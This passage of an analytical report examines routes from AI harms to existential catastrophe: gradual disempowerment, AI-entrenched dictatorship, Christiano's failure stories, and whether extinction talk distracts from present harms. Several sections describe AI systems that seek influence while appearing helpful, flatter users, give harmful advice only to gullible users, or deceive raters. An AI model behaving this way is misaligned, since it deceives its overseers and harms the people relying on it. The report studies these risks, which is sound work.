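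Harms can also limit each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms. Bales acknowledges this but focuses on what could go wrong, because he only wants to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. His paper therefore gives no reason to think that one is likely.

One objection to the third premise is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, noting that COVID-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread across the world, but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19.

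After a collapse, the survivors can try to rebuild. It might be harder to recover from a shift that leaves society working well but takes away people's power to change it.

### Why states and companies have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that society could stop serving people even without a collapse or an AI revolt. States and companies respond to people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because states and companies have needed people's work and cooperation. People can easily overlook how much this need matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

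The three harms could make governments and companies less dependent on people. A government that relies on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to grant political rights. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and most of its customers can afford its products only because they earn wages too. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

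| What people provide | How it gives them influence | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, taxes and spending | They can strike, and states and companies lose money when people can't work | Unemployment, if AI does the work and the state taxes AI companies instead |
| Consent | Governments need votes, or at least people's willingness to obey | Manipulation that wins consent without serving people's interests |
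| Police, soldiers and the threat of protest | Police can refuse orders, and crowds can bring down a government | Surveillance that finds organisers early, and machines that do the work of police |

Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, are already a partial example of this. They depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens, and they can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

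The obvious remedy for mass unemployment is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. If the payments became too small, manipulation might weaken voters' objections and surveillance might prevent protests. Governments could also find it hard to avoid replacing human soldiers and officials with AI, since a country that kept them might fall behind one that didn't.

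Sharma and colleagues expect that before AI replaces workers outright, people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects the assistant's values more than the human's, important work could drift away from what people value while people still appear to be doing it.

The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore has four premises:

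1. Societies serve people largely because they need them.
2. AI will remove most of that need.
3. Votes, laws and property will then be too weak to protect people.
4. People won't be able to win their influence back.

The second depends on how much work AI can do and how cheaply, which economists dispute.

### Who would lose power

Societies have often treated people terribly while depending on their work. Slave owners, for example, denied enslaved people every right. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's societies serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If societies don't, people have less to lose to AI, but they are also less able to resist it.

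Norway is a possible counterexample to the third premise, since it has a large oil income and is a stable democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that such institutions can survive a windfall. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs its people's labour.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that if AI systems are well aligned, some people will keep their power. Wages may disappear, but people will still own the companies and computers and receive the income from them. Their spending will also determine which cultural products sell. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The likely result is therefore extreme concentration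 of power, not the disempowerment of everyone. The post's guess is that the disempowerment of everyone by aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied with historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and could see the revolution happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose power despite great advantages. But the aristocrats and kings lost it to other people, so the examples don't show that everyone could lose power at once.

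*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how that might happen. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete to sell systems that are slightly unaligned but don't seek power. The systems flatter their users and play down the long-term danger, and people adopt beliefs that justify using them. Those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. In experiments, people preferred flattering chatbots and trusted them more, which makes this scenario more plausible.

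For most people, losing power to a few dozen owners would differ little from losing it to machines. Bales counts lasting concentration of power as an existential catastrophe in itself, so the risk would not be much lower even if this objection is right about who would be in charge.

The post also raises the question of whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all, since a well-aligned system might make better decisions than people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A city that lets AI run its buses but could dismiss it next month hasn't lost control of them. But the right to dismiss the AI would be much less useful if nobody in the city still knew how to run the buses.

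### Whether people could recover

Neither mass unemployment nor propaganda is permanent in itself, and societies have recovered from both. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but by the early 1940s employers were short of staff. West Germany became a stable democracy after twelve years of Nazi propaganda.

These recoveries depended on conditions that AI could change. American employers needed workers again, and foreign armies defeated the Nazis. In October 1989 East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. An automated police force might not have held back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all past regimes relied on people, which limited how badly a regime could treat its people for long. This makes history a weaker guide to a world with advanced AI, but it doesn't show that people in that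 world would fail to recover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. People in their scenarios mostly watch as they lose control, but real people organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the US, the EU and China, so people are unlikely to lose influence uniformly across the world.

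Workers' resistance is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but it offers less reassurance about the outcome. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and automation could remove that kind of leverage. The conflict that Jedlička expects could also become a risk factor if it turned violent. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since past escapes don't guarantee that humanity will be as lucky with AI that is cognitively superior to humans.

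*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have stronger AI to help them. But *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that governments should pass it while they still depend on their citizens, because later they may have no reason to. Waiting is sensible only if people will still be able to act once the problem is clear.

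So far, the measured effects are modest. Total US employment has kept growing, and eight weeks of hidden argument from a chatbot barely changed people's views. This is good evidence that today's AI has not disempowered people, but weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would give earlier warning, such as the share of national income that goes to AI instead of workers, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular content that it creates. If these shares rose for years while people's influence held steady, that would count against the theory.

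### How long a dictatorship could last

To make authoritarian rule permanent, AI would have to greatly reduce the chance that a regime falls in any given year. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year. It would last 50 years on average, and its chance of surviving 500 years would be 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. To give it an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, AI would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the original.

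In China, larger police purchases of face-recognition software weakened the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. If software cut the dictatorship's yearly risk of falling by the same share, from 2% to 1.5%, its average life would rise from 50 years to 67. The extra years would be terrible for the people living under it, but the dictatorship would still be far from permanent.

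AI could have a much larger effect if it removed several causes of a dictatorship's collapse at once. Dictators can fall because crowds rise up, soldiers refuse to shoot, officers plan a coup or rivals fight over the succession. Surveillance could expose the organisers of an uprising or a coup. As Kulveit and colleagues note, AI systems that stay under control don't build their own power bases or disobey out of conviction. A ruler might leave them instructions to follow after his death, although his heirs could still fight over who controls them.

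A dictatorship in one country would leave the rest of the world free, and foreign rivals could undermine it. For dictatorship to become an existential catastrophe, one regime would therefore have to dominate the world, or similar regimes would have to take hold almost everywhere. Exports of surveillance technology make it somewhat easier for such regimes to take hold in many countries. But dictatorships also fight each other, and a war between two of them could end both.

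### Present failures as early signs

Even if today's harms never add up to a catastrophe, they might warn of one. This claim has four premises:

1. Some present systems cause harm because their training rewards a proxy objective.
2. Developers will train much more powerful systems in a similar way.
3. People won't correct the resulting faults in time.
4. In a powerful enough system, such a fault would do permanent damage.

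In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this could happen. In the first, AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so society gets better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. A police force might cut reported crime by discouraging complaints, or a company might raise its profits by manipulating customers.

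At first, people notice problems and choose better measures. Later, the systems become too complex for anyone to understand without AI, which is also pursuing something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind. People may be getting richer throughout, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

Christiano's second story is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well until it no longer needs people's approval. It may look just like a helpful system. If many such systems run the economy, they could all stop cooperating at once during a war or another crisis, and people might be unable to manage without them. Christiano saw one reason for hope, which is that training changes systems gradually, so they might learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough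 for this strategy to work.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used social media as a small-scale example of a proxy objective gone wrong. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite him for the idea that a feed may change people's preferences to make them easier to predict. The reasoning is that if a simple program can do this by maximising clicks, a more capable agent with a slightly wrong objective could do far more harm.

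A feed is weak evidence for this. Experiments have shown that X's feed changed people's views, but not that the algorithm had learned to change them to get more clicks later. The company may also be content with the result, in which case the example is better evidence about companies than about machines. A feed also doesn't understand instructions, whereas a more capable system could work out what its operator meant. And a feed can't stop anyone from switching it off, so it provides no evidence for the fourth premise.

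Harm from a click-maximising feed is only weak evidence that advanced agents will be dangerous. As a rough illustration, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that advanced agents will be dangerous, and you would expect such a feed to cause harm with 95% probability if they will be and 80% if they won't. Learning that feeds do cause harm should then raise your estimate only to about 23%. A failure that you would expect in 60% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones would instead raise it to about 43%.

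The most informative failures are therefore those that would be surprising if the training method were sound. GPT-4o's flattery is better evidence than a feed because it went against guidelines OpenAI had already written. The small chatbot that learned to encourage drug use only among gullible users, while advising everyone else well, is also better evidence. Its behavior suggests that a system that is better at reading people may be no safer, and that its faults may be harder to find. Neither system sought lasting influence, so both cases support Christiano's first story more than his second.

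The third premise may be the weakest so far. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and researchers have shown that changing what a feed promotes can slightly reduce hostility. But people mostly correct the faults they can see. Christiano adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never experience a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to prepare for a large one.

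*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the first story is likely enough to be worth worrying about, but doesn't claim that any of its objections is decisive. One difficulty is that measures were imperfect long before AI, when companies already pursued profit and police forces already manipulated crime figures. The story holds only if AI widens the gap between what people measure and what they want faster than people can improve the measures, and present harms don't show that it will.

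### If every system obeyed its operator

If developers solved alignment in the narrow sense, so that every system did what its operator intended, they would rule out some of these routes to catastrophe but not others.

| Route | Would obedience close it? |
|---|---|
| Systems that seek influence for themselves | Yes, unless an operator told them to seek it |
| Proxy objectives that drift from what people want | Only where the operator wants something better than the proxy |
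| A weaker response to pandemics and other threats | Mostly not, because companies may want engagement and propagandists want confusion |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, because every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole needed people less |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | No, and obedience would make it easier |

AI that reliably obeys its users could indirectly help with the routes to existential risk that obedience alone doesn't block. For example, a government that wanted to protect its citizens' influence could use such AI to detect propaganda or plan a fairer tax system. But equally reliable AI could help a government find its opponents if it wanted to end elections.

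Developers could also build AI systems to refuse some orders, as police officers sometimes do. A model that wouldn't help identify peaceful demonstrators would restore part of the check that automation removes. But someone would have to decide which orders it may refuse. The protection is worthless if the ruler decides, and letting an AI company decide would give the company power over governments without a mandate from voters.

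## Whether attention to existential risk comes at the expense of present harms

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A month later the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its complaint is known as the distraction argument, which runs roughly as follows:

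1. People have limited attention and money to spend on the risks of AI.
2. Talk of extinction draws some of both away from present harms.
3. Present harms are certain and extinction is speculative, so the same effort does more good when it goes to present harms.
4. Talk of extinction therefore does damage.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it lets companies look concerned about safety while they do little about the harms they cause now. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also wanted the focus on current problems, so the argument doesn't come only from critics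 of the industry. In 2024 a UK House of Lords committee warned that fears of human extinction must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds that neither side's framing adequately describes what AI may do to poorer countries.

People who worry about extinction can argue, in turn, that attention to present harms comes at the expense of existential risk. A leaked diagnosis or a fake video makes the news because it has already happened, and officials may keep dealing with the latest scandal until it is too late to prevent something irreversible. *Big bang, low bar* describes critics such as *Nature*'s editors as wanting to push existential risk aside or into the distant future.

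The third premise is weaker than it looks. AI has certainly harmed some people, but the size of the harm is often uncertain, as the dispute over junior hiring shows. Certainty also doesn't settle where to spend money. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenges two publications that treat the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade as almost certain. Even if extinction is unlikely, a small chance of it could justify some spending, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. How much to spend depends on what the extra money would achieve.

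### Whether the talk causes the neglect

Swoboda and colleagues test the second premise by splitting it into four claims: that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

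The success of ChatGPT explains both the alarm about existential risk and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, so the alarm need not have caused the growth. Executives also dominate policy debates about tobacco and energy, but there they usually play down the risks. And a company that talked about extinction to avoid regulation might frighten officials into regulating it sooner.

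Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Much of their evidence is that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, which is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors who investigate data leaks, and after a debate about extinction the government pays for two more to test advanced models. Nobody has stopped investigating leaks. But if the government would otherwise have hired those two to investigate leaks as well, the debate has still cost the victims something. (One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.)

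Legislatures have sometimes addressed both present harms and catastrophic risk. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This fits the claim that attention to present harms comes at the expense of catastrophic risk better than it fits the opposite claim, although Newsom objected to the burden on the state's AI companies and to the bill's focus on the largest models. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other.

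Britain offers a better example of a trade-off. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body may therefore drop work on some present harms when it narrows its focus. But talk of extinction may not have caused the change, since the new priorities included fraud and child abuse as well as biological weapons.

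### What people think after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this argument on the public. The experiments ran in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and some in the UK. Some participants read the headlines and opening text of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various risks.

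The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
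| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for results that might look significant by chance. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42, which critics would predict, narrowly missed the usual threshold (an adjusted P value of 0.051 against 0.05). The June experiment didn't find this fall, and it deserves more weight because it had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category. Its published P value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

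*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats these results as proof that attention to existential risk does not distract from present harms. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is sensible, because a participant can become more worried about extinction and job losses at the same time, but a minister who has spent £10 million on one programme can't spend it on another. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not years of coverage, and the people who set budgets and write laws may react differently from the public. A more direct test would track the staff and spending of regulators after their governments began working on extinction risk, and compare them with similar regulators elsewhere.

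Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings haven't produced sustained mobilisation, whereas concern about AI rises when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

### How experts rank the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

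Experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers treated as comparable, such as a total surveillance state. The experts judged that if governments and companies took no new measures, the five most severe risks would be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

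The next table gives the average estimates for the risks closest to this report's subject, assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, with precautions |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Between 5% and 10% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Between 5% and 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 9% |
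| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |

Without new precautions, experts put the chance of a catastrophe at about 17% from AI that pursues its own goals and 21.5% from dangerous capabilities. They expected ordinary precautions to cut both figures by nearly half, and they then considered unemployment and inequality about as likely to cause a catastrophe as either one. Privacy ranks lower partly because the study groups deliberate surveillance with disinformation.

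These are not estimates of existential risk, because a financial loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic and humanity would recover from it. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures for privacy and for dangerous capabilities came from different people. A gap of two or three points between them therefore means little. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that worried experts may have been more willing to take part.

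The experts disagreed about which risks were most worrying. Each could choose three of the 24 risks, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Disinformation and influence appeared on 22.1%, just ahead of dangerous capabilities on 21.6%. Experts also disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no past record.

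They agreed more about who is vulnerable and who should act. They judged users and the public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. The study defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median. Where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met this test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

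The study ranked risks by severity but did not cover the cost of reducing each one, so its ranking is not enough to decide how to divide spending. A lesser harm that a simple rule would prevent may deserve attention before a greater one that nobody knows how to stop.

### Remedies for one concern or both

Audits can address both present harms and existential risk if auditors test for both. Someone with access to a model could check in the same week whether it reveals personal data and whether it deceives its operator.

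Incident reports can do the same, depending on what counts as an incident. Australia's review of the Medicare break-in recommended that the government consider a reporting duty, which would warn the owners of a breached website sooner and show researchers how often agents exceed their instructions. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk is narrower. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone, so it wouldn't cover the clinic's assistant that revealed a diagnosis.

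Limits on proxy objectives may help with both present harms and existential risk, but existing proposals mostly address feeds. In September 2025 New York's attorney general proposed rules that would stop social media companies from ranking posts for under-18s by predicted interest unless a parent consents. Without consent, children would get something like a chronological feed. The rules would do little about advanced agents because they wouldn't change how those agents are trained. A limit on training chatbots for users' approval would do more to address both problems, since that method can reward flattery now and might teach a more capable system to deceive the people who rate it.

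Income support mainly addresses unemployment. In September 2025, US Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by leading AI companies, to help workers displaced by AI. The fund might prevent some unrest, but it wouldn't stop a system from escaping human control.

Tests for dangerous capabilities mainly address catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to assessing their most advanced models for four risks: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These assessments don't help workers who lose their jobs to AI, such as an insurer's clerks, but the work on manipulation could also protect voters.

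Testing models can't fix every present harm or existential risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that problems caused by competition or the replacement of workers may also need competition policy and labour protections.

### Where the two concerns conflict

Some measures against catastrophe do make present harms worse. To stop people from using a chatbot to design a biological weapon, a company has to examine what its users type, including the librarian's questions about her illness. One expert in the Delphi study wrote that infrastructure providers can't be responsible for anything "unless you are willing to compromise entirely on privacy rights". The comment concerned discrimination, but it applies equally to a cloud company that has to look for dangerous work on its servers. (The same conflict can arise between two present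 harms. OpenAI could report what Iranian propagandists had asked ChatGPT to write because it could inspect their conversations.)

The librarian could avoid this by running a model on her own computer, but so could someone who wanted to build a weapon. If governments banned powerful downloadable models for that reason, both would have to use a company's service, and the few companies able to offer one would gain power. A ban could therefore reduce one of the five most severe risks while increasing another, concentration of power, which the experts thought had an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody took new precautions.

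Research priorities can conflict too. Swoboda and colleagues note that people worried about current AI may want developers to remove bias from training data, while people worried about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent it. Alignment research can also worsen present harms, since more obedient AI is better at replacing claims clerks and identifying demonstrators.

Careful design can reduce some of these harms. A company could use software to flag conversations about a few kinds of weapon, and let staff read only the flagged ones. But if a service had 500 million users and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, staff would still read the private conversations of 50,000 people.
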